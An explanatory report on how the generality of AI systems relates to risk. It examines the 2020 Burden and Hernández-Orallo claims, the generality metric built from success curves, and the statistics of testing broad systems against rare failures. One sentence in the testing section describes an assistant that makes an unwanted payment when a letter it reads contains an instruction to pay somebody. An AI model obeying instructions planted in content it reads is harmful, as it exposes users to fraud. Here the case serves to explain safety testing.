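# Generality and AI risk: slower safety guarantees, failures on hard tasks, and predictability on easy ones

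## The argument and its terms

In everyday speech, the generality of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the range of things it can do well. A program that only plays chess has almost no generality, a home assistant that answers letters and fills in tax forms has much more, and the language models behind today's chatbots and software agents have more still. AI safety researchers have long worried about highly general systems, usually under the name artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of the mental work people do. Much of that worry is about power. A separate question is whether generality itself adds risk when a general system is no more powerful than a specialised one.

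Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, gave a brief answer to it. Theirs is a five-page position paper for SafeAI, a workshop that met in New York in February 2020, and the part on generality and risk takes up a single paragraph. Four claims are packed into it:

1. A system that is good at a wider range of tasks needs more time before anyone can construct safety guarantees for it.
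2. If overall capability stays the same, a more general system does worse on hard tasks.
3. Hard tasks may be more dangerous than easy ones, especially where people do not understand them.
4. A more general system is more predictable to someone who knows how hard the task is. It is reassuring, they write, to know that an automated assistant will work well for all easy tasks.

The paper presents the claim that risk rises with generality as an intuition ("We can intuit") and offers neither data nor citations for any of the four claims. Its stated aim was to persuade other researchers to stop treating intelligence as a single thing and to measure its parts.

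The worry rests on two arguments. The first is about guarantees, which affect what people know about a system. A slow guarantee doesn't change how harmful the system is, so the delay creates risk only if somebody uses the system without waiting for the guarantee. The second is about performance, and it depends on both the claim that general systems do worse on hard tasks and the claim that hard tasks are dangerous. It also depends on an assumption the paper doesn't state, that the harm comes from failing at a hard task. If the hard task is itself harmful, such as breaking into a bank's network, a system that does worse at it is safer.

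The paper belongs to a longer effort to identify which properties of AI systems matter for safety. In *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues had already catalogued dozens of them, from whether an operator can interrupt a system to whether the system has a model of itself. They acknowledged that they had not fully considered performance, autonomy and generality. *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*, a project at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), addresses generality directly. It contrasts a machine translation system with a versatile home assistant, and asks whether the second kind of machine brings "higher risks and unknowns" along with its greater potential. It also asks whether a general system with limited capability is safer than a less general one with higher capability.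 The four claims are an early attempt to answer that question.

### Capability, generality and control

The paper measures capability and generality using a method from item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams. Each task gets a difficulty score, based either on its own properties, such as the length of a sum, or on how often others fail at it. Plotting a system's success rate against difficulty gives what the literature calls an agent characteristic curve, or more plainly a "success curve". For most systems, the curve starts high for easy tasks and falls as tasks get harder.

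Capability is how good a system is at the kind of work its designers built it for. A translation program that can handle a menu and a news report but garbles a contract is less capable than one that also gets the contract right. Burden and Hernández-Orallo measure capability as the area under the success curve, which is roughly how hard a task the system can manage. They prefer the area to an average score because the average depends on how many tasks in the test are far too hard for the system. In one of their examples, a simple learning agent has an average score of 0.28 and a capability of 3.32. Adding more and more tasks that the agent cannot solve would push its average towards zero but leave the area at 3.32.

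In this argument, both too little and too much capability can be dangerous. A very incompetent system does not do its job, though people can at least foresee that danger. When a system is more capable than its overseers, they cannot fully foresee what it will do.

The paper defines generality in two ways in one paragraph. It begins with the everyday sense, the number and types of domains in which a system performs well. Because there is no agreed list of domains to count, it then defines generality by how sharply the success curve drops. This report calls the first sense *breadth*, meaning the number and variety of tasks a system does well, and the second *steepness*, meaning how abruptly its success falls from near-certain to near-zero as tasks get harder.

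Steepness is the less intuitive of the two. For example, one clerk might get every routine form right and every complicated one wrong, while another occasionally gets a complicated case right but also gets an occasional change of address wrong. The first clerk has the steeper curve and is therefore more general by this definition. The authors acknowledge that this can seem "quite counterintuitive" and that it does not capture performance across very different areas. They use "generality" to mean the gradient of the curve for the rest of the paper.

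Control here means how deliberate and unvarying the agent's own behaviour is. If two couriers both deliver on time, the one who takes the same road every day has more control than the one who varies his route. The measure is based on entropy, a standard quantity for how widely something is spread over its possibilities, which here are the situations the agent passes through on its way. Less spread means more control. The argument is that control should lower risk, because a deliberate agent is easier to predict. A contrasting example is a personal assistant that fails at some easy tasks because it goes about them too randomly. The argument applies only if the agent's goals are safe.

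The same pages also discuss control over the environment, meaning power over one's surroundings, and raise the concern that too much of it would take freedom away from others. The prediction that control lowers risk applies instead to the kind of control in the courier example.

### Which generality each claim is about

The claim that safety guarantees take longer for more general systems depends on breadth. The stated reason is that a more general system is adept at a wide range of tasks. A steep performance curve is not a reason to expect slower guarantees. A pocket calculator, for example, has about as steep a curve as possible, because it gets every sum right until the numbers outgrow its display, but it takes little time to check.

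In the claims about hard tasks and predictability, "generality" means the steepness of the success curve, which the paper abbreviates as ACC. The paper signals this change of meaning before the first of these claims ("if we use the generality notion from the ACC"), but it presents the results together as effects of one thing called generality.

An example shows why the two claims about steepness belong together. Suppose one system solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it, while another solves half the tasks at every difficulty up to 10 and none above it. The area under each curve is 5, so the two systems have equal capability.

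| Task difficulty | Steep system | Shallow system |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | always succeeds | succeeds half the time |
| 7 | never succeeds | succeeds half the time |

When the area under the curve is fixed, any gain in success on easier tasks must be offset by a loss on harder ones. This is why the steep system is reliable at difficulty 3 and weak at difficulty 7. The claim about hard tasks is therefore close to arithmetic, and hard to dispute as long as the area is fixed.

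The claim, though, compares only systems of equal capability. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) worked out the measure properly a year later in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, and one property they list is that capability can rise with no loss of generality. If the whole curve shifts to the right, it stays just as steep and the system gets better at hard tasks. The claim therefore does not imply that next year's more general system will do worse on hard tasks than this year's, if its developers have also raised its capability.

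A system can have either breadth or steepness without the other. The calculator is steep and narrow. An assistant that sometimes correctly answers a difficult legal question but sometimes misreads a train timetable is broad and shallow. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also raise the possibility of a generic assistant that can do a wide range of simple things and nothing else, which would be broad and steep but not very capable.

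Steepness and breadth are still connected through the choice of tasks. If a test includes many kinds of tasks, a system that neglects one kind will fail some easy ones, and its curve cannot be steep. A steep curve therefore implies breadth, up to the difficulty where the curve falls, but only if the tasks are varied. The reassuring assistant in the 2020 paper works for *all* easy tasks, so it needs a steep curve on tasks as varied as its users' requests, not just on whatever test was available.

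A system that is more general in the sense that makes safety guarantees slow is not necessarily more general in the sense that makes behaviour predictable, and this matters when weighing the risk against the reassurance. The broad, shallow assistant is slow to vet and unreliable even on easy tasks, so it has the first of the paper's risks without the reassurance. The calculator is predictable on easy tasks and takes almost no effort to vet.

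Later writers on AI governance mostly use "generality" to mean breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade it on six levels, from no ability in any domain to the full suite of human cognitive tasks. They put AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, one level above the bottom, a Waymo self-driving car one level above that, and ChatGPT-3.5 one level higher again. Like Burden and Hernández-Orallo, they think general agents bring distinctive problems, including unexpected behaviour when people use them in contexts nobody anticipated. But they link the difficulty of checking an agent mainly to the complexity of its goals. They link the level of risk mainly to how much the agent can affect its surroundings, and on that measure the car ranks well above the chatbot. If they are right, breadth is one of several causes of slow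 safety guarantees, and perhaps not the largest.

### What counts as a safety guarantee

Burden and Hernández-Orallo do not define "safety guarantee". A workable definition is a justified claim, with stated confidence and conditions, that a system will not cause a specified harm. A bank might claim with 99% confidence, for example, that its assistant will make no payment without the account holder's approval, provided customers reach it through the bank's own app. Such claims usually rest on one of test evidence, proof or a safety case. Test evidence comes from running the system on many inputs, including red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour. Proof is a mathematical demonstration that a harmful behaviour cannot occur, or that its probability stays below some figure. A safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough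 for a stated use, and it can draw on both tests and proofs. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) caution in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities, and that current methods of proof cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems will behave.

Breadth should slow this work down because a general system has no fixed list of tasks to test. In their earlier survey, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues distinguish such systems from "menu" systems, which do several tasks from a fixed repertoire. A tester can check every task on a menu, but with a general system the tester has to argue from the listed tasks to tasks that nobody wrote down.

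### The grid world

The paper's only worked example is a toy problem in which an agent moves one square at a time across a rectangular grid and must reach a goal square within a set number of steps. Some squares are pits, and an agent that enters one stays there until the episode ends. The difficulty of a grid is 1 minus the probability that an agent moving at random would reach the goal, so a grid that the random agent solves 30% of the time has difficulty 0.7. Risk is the probability of falling into a pit, averaged over all the grids.

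The paper describes a few agents but reports no measurements. An agent that succeeds only when the goal is nearby counts as general but not very capable. One that succeeds only when the goal lies in the upper half of the grid counts as specialised, since it fails even on easy grids when the goal is lower down. The random wanderer has medium generality, low capability and very little control.

They argue for only one result in this setting, which concerns control. They define an agent's control on a grid as *H*max − *H*, where *H* is the entropy of the squares the agent can be expected to visit and *H*max is its largest possible value. They average this over the grids where the agent succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ. They reason that if control goes up, the agent scatters less on those grids, so it strays less often from the successful path and falls into fewer pits.

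The step is plausible, but it applies only to grids where falls are already rare. A fall into a pit rules out success, so on the grids included in the average, the chance of a fall is at most δ, or one episode in twenty when δ is 0.05. The chance can be higher only on grids where the agent fails more often, and the definition of control excludes those.

The claims about generality would need those same grids. The paper remarks that many capable and general agents in this setting may carry a high risk, but it does not derive this, and failure in the toy example is not necessarily dangerous. An agent that stood still on every hard grid would fail them all without falling into a pit, while another with the same success curve might fail each one by walking into a pit. The two would have identical capability, steepness and breadth, but very different risk.

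## Measuring generality by how success falls with difficulty

Burden and Hernández-Orallo described steepness as "some kind of proxy" for the slope of the success curve but did not give a general formula for it. In their 2021 article, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used "generality" to mean steepness rather than breadth. They gave a formula for it and applied it to people, apes, monkeys, rats and machines.

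Real curves are seldom smooth enough for us to measure their steepness by the slope at the point where they fall fastest. In the 2021 data, for example, the success rate of one program tested on letter puzzles jumps up and down as the puzzles get harder, so no single slope describes its curve. The measure of steepness was meant to be a number that anyone could compute from any set of results.

### From success rates to spread

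The calculation starts from the success rate ψ(h), the share of tasks at difficulty h that the system gets right. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) presents an early form of this curve and supports it by noting that a single average would hide cases where one agent does worse than another at difficulty 3 but better at difficulty 7.

Capability is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

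A success rate has no unit, so the area has the same unit as difficulty. If difficulty is the number of digits in a sum, a capability of 5 means the system can manage sums of roughly five digits.

Curves of very different shapes can enclose the same area. The next quantity captures where the area lies, by weighting each success by the difficulty of the task:

M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

Statisticians call this a first moment. Dividing it by capability gives the average difficulty of the tasks the system solves. Suppose a system solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing above it. Its successes lie evenly between zero and that point, so their average difficulty is exactly half the capability. Any other curve with the same area has some of its successes further to the right, which pushes the average above half. Spread converts that excess into a distance on the difficulty scale:

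S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Generality is then 1 divided by S. A perfect step has a spread of zero, so its generality is infinite.

These formulas are more intuitive if we imagine that a system has a breaking point on each attempt and succeeds whenever the task is easier than that. As long as the success curve never rises, capability is the average breaking point and spread is the standard deviation of the breaking points. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove the result about spread for curves that fall in the shape of a normal distribution, but it also holds for other falling curves, because 2M is the average of the squared breaking points.

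Three systems, tested on difficulties from 0 to 10, show how the numbers vary. A is the steep system from the earlier comparison, B is the shallow one, and C is between them.

| System | Success up to 5 | Success from 5 to 10 | Capability Ψ | Moment M | Spread S | Generality 1/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | infinite |
| B | 50% | 50% | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| C | 90% | 10% | 5 | 15 | 2.24 | 0.45 |

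For C, the easier half of the scale contributes 0.9 × 12.5 to the moment and the harder half contributes 0.1 × 37.5, for a total of 15. Doubling 15 and subtracting 5 squared gives 5, and the square root of 5 is about 2.24. C breaks at 0 on one attempt in ten, at 5 on eight in ten, and at 10 on one in ten. B breaks at 0 half the time and at 10 the other half. All three have an average breaking point of 5, but they could do very different amounts of harm, depending on which tasks are dangerous.

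Spread is in units of difficulty, so a spread of 2 on mazes and a spread of 2 on letter puzzles are not comparable. The article therefore rescales it, using two landmarks. If the hardest task has difficulty q, a system with a flat curve has a squared spread of Ψ(q − Ψ). The worst possible curve is a step turned back to front, with failure on everything easy and success on everything hard, and its squared spread is twice as large. Normalised generality runs from +1 for a perfect step, through 0 for a flat curve, to −1 for the reversed step:

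γ = 1 − S² / (Ψ(q − Ψ))

On this scale A scores 1, B scores 0 and C scores 0.8. The formula printed in the article also takes the square root of the rescaled quantity, which is negative for every curve steeper than flat, so A and C would have no score. Dropping the root, as here, restores the range the article describes. Taking the root of the absolute value and then putting back the minus sign would also restore it, and C would then score 0.89. The systems rank in the same order either way, but their scores differ, so it would be unwise to read much into the second decimal place of the published averages.

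In a later paper, *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose generality as the basis for evaluating language models, but they use the name for a different quantity. They start from average success over a distribution of tasks, on which A, B and C tie at 50% if all difficulties are equally common. They rightly argue that an average cannot separate a system that fails on trivial tasks from one that fails on the hardest, so they turn to spread. Their spread measures how far the difficulties of a system's successes lie from their average. It is 3.23 for A instead of 0, and it grows with capability. By their formula, a system that solved everything up to difficulty 8 and nothing beyond would have a spread of 6.53, against 6.45 for B, which succeeds half the time at every difficulty. The first system would therefore count as less general than B, even though it is perfectly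 reliable up to its limit.

### Predictability for someone who knows the difficulty

The argument that steep systems are predictable depends on a property called task transitivity: if a fully general agent (one with zero spread) solves a task, it also solves every easier task. Similarly, if two agents both have zero spread, the more capable one solves everything the other solves. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that general agents are more predictable in what they can and cannot do, provided that people have some notion of how difficult the task is.

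A steeper curve makes success easier to predict only if the task's difficulty is known. Suppose someone has to guess whether a system will succeed at a task drawn evenly from difficulties 0 to 10. Without knowing the difficulty, they will be right half the time for any of the three systems. If they know both the difficulty and the system's curve, they will be right every time about A, nine times in ten about C, and still only half the time about B.

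Transitivity holds exactly only when spread is zero, and real systems have some spread. C will occasionally solve a task of difficulty 8 and fail one of difficulty 3. On comparing agents, Hernández-Orallo (2018) warns in *I.G*, an early report on the measure, that one system's curve can cover another's even when the first fails tasks that the second solves. A system that solves 95% of tasks at every difficulty may fail some that a 90% system solves. So an operator who replaces an old assistant with a better one can't assume that everything that worked before will still work.

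That report counts a task as solved when the system's expected result clears a threshold, which one of its examples sets at being correct 70% of the time. A system's curve could then be a perfect step even if the system failed three in ten attempts at the tasks counted as solved. That failure rate might be acceptable for film recommendations but not for payments, where the threshold would have to be as strict as the safety guarantee that depends on it.

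A system can also be predictable without its success falling steeply as difficulty rises. If system A's curve is reversed, so that it fails everything up to difficulty 5 and solves everything from 5 to 10, it has the lowest possible normalised generality. Yet anyone who knows the curve and a task's difficulty can predict the result perfectly. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) uses a definition of generality that comes closer to measuring predictability alone. It adds up how much a system's results vary within each level of difficulty and divides 1 by the total. Neither A nor its reversed version has any variation within a level, so both get an infinite score. The 2021 formula gives them different scores because it also takes account of the difficulties at which each system succeeds.

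The 2021 formula suits the 2020 paper's reassurance better, because an assistant that predictably fails at all easy tasks is not reassuring. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo make a similar point with a calculator that can multiply only even numbers. Anyone could learn the rule its failures follow, but people would not call it general for multiplication, whereas they would call an ordinary calculator general. A general system, in this sense, should fail only because a task is too hard for it.

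### People, animals and machines

To measure how steep real curves are, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues computed normalised generality for a range of subjects and tests, then correlated it with capability within each group. A negative correlation would mean that the more capable members of a group tend to have shallower curves.

| Test | Subjects | Mean normalised generality | Correlation with capability |
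|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Image recognition | people, macaques and six neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering odours | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |

The mazes are lattices scattered with dots, and the player has to find a route that collects as many dots as possible. Each person got 23 mazes, with difficulty based on features such as maze size and the number of steps. The average score of 0.31 is well below that of a step-shaped curve, and about 13% of people scored below zero, meaning they did worse on the easier mazes. A possible explanation is that some of them followed a personal strategy, such as grabbing the nearest dots or keeping to the middle, which works on some mazes and not on others. Other people had very steep curves, so the average describes individuals poorly.

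In the letter series, people continued a sequence of letters or filled a gap in one. The difficulty score came from a theoretical measure of the computation needed to produce the sequence and did not depend on people's results. It still predicted human success moderately well, which is evidence that a steep fall in success with difficulty need not be an artefact of scoring tasks by who fails them.

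Twelve computer programs took the same letter test. Two of them, built around arithmetic progressions, reached high capability but had lower generality than most of the people. They solved some difficult series of the kind they were built for but missed simple series that followed another rule, which is the study's clearest example of the pattern a low generality score is meant to detect. MagicHaskeller, which was not designed for letter series, scored in the same range as the people on both capability and generality.

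The image test compared 1,472 people and five macaques with six neural networks. Each saw a distorted picture of an object for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two clear pictures showed the same object. On the easiest pictures (difficulty 2 or less), people and macaques always scored above 0.6, while each network scored 0.6 or lower on some. The very high correlation between generality and capability is less informative because the pictures covered a narrow range of difficulty, and the authors acknowledge that the experiment's design may be enough to produce the correlation.

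On another benchmark, however, simple agents that learn by trial and error had about the same capability as people but steeper curves, which means they were more general. The task was set in a small artificial environment, so success at it is weak evidence about machines that deal with the public.

The correlations bear on a question from the study of human intelligence. Charles Spearman, who introduced the idea of a general factor behind test scores, also proposed that this factor is weaker in more able groups. In *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, Hernandez-Orallo asks a similar question about AI, whether the methods that perform best are also the most general. If steepness fell as capability rose, more capable systems would be less predictable and so offer less reassurance. The 2021 data give little sign of this, since most of the correlations are near zero or positive.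 The one clearly negative correlation comes from a test where using a different difficulty scale makes it positive.

This is weak evidence about present systems because the machines in the study are chess programs, game-playing agents, image networks and small puzzle solvers, and none is a modern language model. The study's remark that humans tend to be more general than "present-day AI systems" refers to the AI of 2021.

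### The difficulty scale

The rats have the lowest average score. They had to tell a new smell from those they had already met, and the researchers used the number of smells to remember, up to about 70, as the difficulty. Most rats had nearly flat curves, which the authors take as a reason to doubt that rats have a fixed memory capacity beyond which they fail. The measure can't show whether the rats' abilities are patchy or the number of smells isn't what makes a trial hard for them. If the scale is wrong in this way, the rats may be perfectly consistent by some other standard.

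A classic data set of measurements from 150 irises shows how much the choice of difficulty measure matters. In this example, 419 computer classifiers each labeled the flowers as one of three species. One measure rates a flower as hard if many of the ten flowers most similar to it belong to another species. The other rates it as hard if a decision tree needs many questions to classify it.

| Difficulty scale for the irises | Mean normalised generality | Correlation with capability | Most general classifier |
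|---|---|---|---|
| Closest matches | 0.75 | −0.32 | a tree combined with a simple probability model |
| Questions in the tree | 0.84 | 0.11 | a support vector machine |

With the same classifiers and flowers, changing only the scale changed the winner and reversed the correlation. The most capable classifier also changed, from a neural network to a much simpler linear method.

Both of those scales are reasonable, but they differ on which flowers are hard. The choice of scale can cause problems even when everyone agrees on the order of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo notes that stretching the scale, for example by taking logarithms, changes the area under the curve. For the three example systems, squaring each difficulty and dividing by 10 keeps the scale between 0 and 10 and the tasks in the same order, but a task of difficulty 5 now has difficulty 2.5.

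| System | Capability, original scale | Capability, squared scale | Spread, squared scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 2.45 |

A still has a perfect step, and would on any scale that kept the order. But the three systems no longer have equal capability, although only the scale has changed. The claim that a more general system does worse on hard tasks compares systems of equal capability, so A and B are no longer a fair pair for the comparison. Anyone who makes this claim about two real systems has to defend the spacing of the scale as well as the order of the tasks.

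Hernández-Orallo recommends scales with an additive unit, so that the step from 2 to 3 means as much as the step from 7 to 8. The grid-world scale in the 2020 paper doesn't have this property. It bases a grid's difficulty on how often a randomly moving agent fails, so a grid that the random agent solves once in a hundred tries has difficulty 0.99, and one that it solves once in ten thousand has difficulty 0.9999. The second is far harder to solve by luck, yet an agent that masters both has a capability less than 0.01 higher than one that masters only the first. Nearly all of the very hard grids fall in the last hundredth of the scale, where success or failure hardly affects the area.

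A difficulty scale based on how often other systems fail depends on which systems are included. If someone adds many copies of one eccentric program to the comparison group, the tasks it solves become "easy", and ordinary systems look eccentric. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that this is simple to do with software, and that it doesn't affect scales based on the tasks themselves. Researchers have since built task-based scales for language models, and these scales matter for predicting what the models will do.

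The paper also recommends including tasks so trivial that every system succeeds and tasks so hard that every system fails. Its own mazes fall short of this, with difficulties from about 9 to 19 and none near zero. A steep curve over that range would not be evidence about trivial mazes, which a promise about "all easy tasks" has to cover.

### Steep curves and breadth

Even with an ideal scale, the formula can give a very high score to a narrow system such as a pocket calculator. Breadth is usually graded differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and metrics, describes the levels proposed by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel as based on the number and diversity of tasks an agent masters. These levels don't take the shape of a success curve into account.

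Mixing many kinds of task into one test brings the two senses closer together. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary agents that both score 62.5% on 24 questions from four domains. The first fails every question from one domain, at all levels of difficulty, but it gets a fair share right in every group of questions, so a simple check on how much its scores vary would rank it as the more general. The second solves the easy questions in every domain and fails as they get harder. The first agent's success rate is nearly flat when plotted against difficulty, while the second's falls steeply, so the measure correctly ranks the second as more general.

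It works there because the neglected domain makes up much of the test. Suppose instead that a test covers a hundred kinds of task in equal numbers at every difficulty from 0 to 10. A system solves 99 kinds perfectly up to difficulty 5, solves nothing harder, and fails every task of the remaining kind. Its success rate up to difficulty 5 is 99%, its spread is about 0.5, and its normalised generality is 0.99. If the remaining kind is recognising a medical emergency, that score could make people dangerously overconfident in the system.

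System C's curve is ambiguous in a similar way. Up to difficulty 5 the system fails one task in ten, and the curve is the same whether those failures are random or all belong to one kind of task. An operator who knew that they all belonged to one kind, and which kind, could keep the system away from it, but no such precaution exists for random failures. To find out which is the case, a tester would need a separate curve for each kind of task, and the set of curves would never be complete for a system with no fixed list of tasks.

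## Why broader systems take longer to test

The claim that safety guarantees take longer for more general systems is about breadth, not steepness. Burden and Hernández-Orallo do not quantify the delay. Elementary statistics can quantify it for guarantees that rest on test evidence, and also shows that breadth causes no delay under some conditions.

### The arithmetic of clean trials

Suppose a bank wants to claim that its assistant mishandles fewer than one request in 10,000. Testers send it requests and count how many it gets through without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bank can claim a rate below p with confidence C once that probability has fallen to 1 − C, which happens at

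n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95% confidence that an assistant fails at most once in 10,000 requests takes 29,956 trials, or roughly 30,000, with no failures. An assistant that fails at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through that many without a failure. Dividing 3 by the target rate gives nearly the same number of trials. This number is a minimum, because a test plan that allows one failure needs about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

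Breadth starts to matter when the assistant handles many kinds of request, from lost cards to mortgage questions, and the bank wants the claim to hold for each kind. The formula itself does not include breadth.

| Claim about an assistant with 20 kinds of task | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10,000 on the expected mix of requests | 30,000 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 for each kind, with 95% confidence in each bound | 600,000 |
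| The same, with 95% confidence that all 20 bounds hold together | 1.2 million |
| Below 1 in 10,000 for each pair of kinds, with 95% confidence in each bound | 5.7 million |

The total rises to 1.2 million because testing twenty kinds gives the bank twenty chances to be wrong. If all twenty were just over the limit, about one would pass its test by luck, so a bank that switched on each kind that passed could easily switch on a bad one. To keep the total chance of such a mistake at 5%, the bank has to allow each kind a twentieth of that, which doubles the trials per kind to about 60,000. A bank that would release the assistant only if all twenty kinds passed could stay with 600,000 trials, since a single bad kind would block the release at least 95% of the time.

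When one task can interfere with another, testers need to check pairs of tasks as well as individual ones. An assistant may read letters safely and make payments safely, yet make a payment it shouldn't when a letter contains an instruction to pay somebody. Twenty kinds of task form 190 pairs, and forty kinds form 780. Doubling the number of kinds therefore doubles the work of testing them individually and roughly quadruples the work of testing them in pairs.

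The bank can avoid all of this by bounding only the overall failure rate. If it draws its test requests from the mix it expects customers to send, this takes 30,000 trials, however many kinds of request there are. But a rare kind of request could still fail far more often than the average. If reports of stolen cards make up 1% of use, they could fail once in 100 times and add only 1 in 10,000 to the overall rate. The test would include only about 300 of these reports, and even if the system handled all of them correctly, that would support a bound no better than 1 in 100.

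A pooled bound also stops being valid when the mix of requests changes. If stolen-card reports rose to 20% of requests after a data breach, the assistant's overall failure rate could reach 1 in 500 even though the assistant itself hadn't changed. A bound that holds for every possible mix must hold even when every request is of the worst kind, so it takes at least as much testing as a separate bound for each kind. Broader systems therefore take longer to test when the guarantee must hold for each kind of use, or when nobody knows the mix. A broad system takes no longer to test than a narrow one if its pattern of use is stable and well recorded and its users care only about the average.

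### Rare failures in software and driving

Engineers were doing this arithmetic for single-purpose systems long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a common requirement for civil airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met this requirement would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

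In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long testers would wait for the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The wait is 1.14 million years with one copy under test and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and a single failure would still be very weak statistical evidence.

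They also examined a popular shortcut, the reliability growth model. Testers record how the failure rate drops as programmers find and fix bugs, then fit a curve and extrapolate. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. According to the fitted curve, the program would be reliable enough to fly after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Testers find the bugs that cause frequent failures early, and the bugs that remain rarely cause any. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini discuss, about twelve times as much testing came with less than a fourfold increase in the average time to the next failure.

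As a rule of thumb, they calculate that an assessor who starts with no opinion about a program, and then watches it run for a thousand hours without failing, should give it an even chance of surviving another thousand. Anyone who claims much more than that must base the extra confidence on something other than the test. In one of their examples, an assessor who needs a typical time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must more or less have believed the million-hour figure before testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, a widely used standard for safety-related systems, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but also acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

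In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to self-driving cars. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. The table shows how far, and for how long, a fleet would have to drive to support three claims about each rate with 95% confidence. The times assume 100 cars driving 24 hours a day at 25 miles per hour.

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries |
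|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, after a perfect test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

Both columns cover the same vehicle on the same range of roads and differ only in how rare the harm is. Rarity can easily affect testing time more than breadth does. Showing that a system fails at most once in 1,000 trials on each of 1,000 kinds of task takes about 3 million trials without a failure, while showing that it fails at most once in a billion trials on a single kind takes about 3 billion. An autopilot can therefore take far longer to test than a chatbot, so it is safe to say that breadth slows guarantees only when comparing systems that have to meet the same standard.

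### Restricting where a system operates

Kalra and Paddock's figures are for cars that can drive anywhere a person can. Companies have put driverless cars on public roads by promising that they can drive in far fewer places. The driverless taxi company Waymo reports that, by the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. It calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

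A restricted domain takes less time to test mainly because fewer conditions need their own evidence. Waymo's comparison, for example, leaves out freeways and takes its human benchmark from the same cities and types of road, adjusted for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The adjustment matters because crash rates vary a good deal by place. The human benchmark for serious crashes is 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. Waymo reports results for an individual city only when it has driven enough miles there, and Atlanta, with 8.6 million miles, has no result yet for one of the four measures.

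If the bank started with three kinds of request instead of twenty, bounding each kind separately would take 90,000 trials instead of 600,000, and the number of pairs would fall from 190 to 3. Adding a fourth kind later would take another 30,000 trials and add three more pairs. If the bank eventually wants all twenty, the total is no smaller, but customers can use the tested part before the rest is tested.

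Test evidence covers only the domain it comes from. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) make this point about Waymo, whose cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini could find no way to use tests in one environment to predict a program's reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure how demanding an environment is for software. Their example was operating systems, whose reliability differs greatly from site to site.

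Much of the statistical evidence on the safety of Waymo's cars came from a taxi service that was already open to the public. Waymo describes its crash record as "retrospective validation" and says that it judges readiness through its safety case. Restricting the domain reduced what the company had to test, but it still could not establish safety by test-driving alone before anyone rode in the cars.

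### General-purpose models

Developers can restrict a self-driving car to the streets on its map. A general-purpose language model accepts almost any request, and its developers cannot list the uses in advance. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) describes open-ended inputs as a distinguishing feature of such models. Without a list of uses, the number of kinds to multiply by 30,000 is undefined.

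Boaz Barak's 2025 essay *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* contrasts this with aviation, where safety engineers could track a simple outcome, such as whether the plane landed safely. Even so, it took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre by a factor of roughly a hundred. Barak argues that a system with general intelligence can go wrong in as many ways as people can when they use their own intelligence, from misinformation to direct physical harm. The bank would then need a set of trials for each kind of harm as well as for each kind of task, although graders can check one trial for several harms.

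A company can still limit what a deployed model can do, even if people can ask it anything. This is the nearest equivalent to a map. If the bank's assistant only has tools for replacing cards and checking balances, it cannot make a payment, however strange the request. This leaves fewer harmful actions to test, but the assistant could still give bad advice on any subject a customer brings up.

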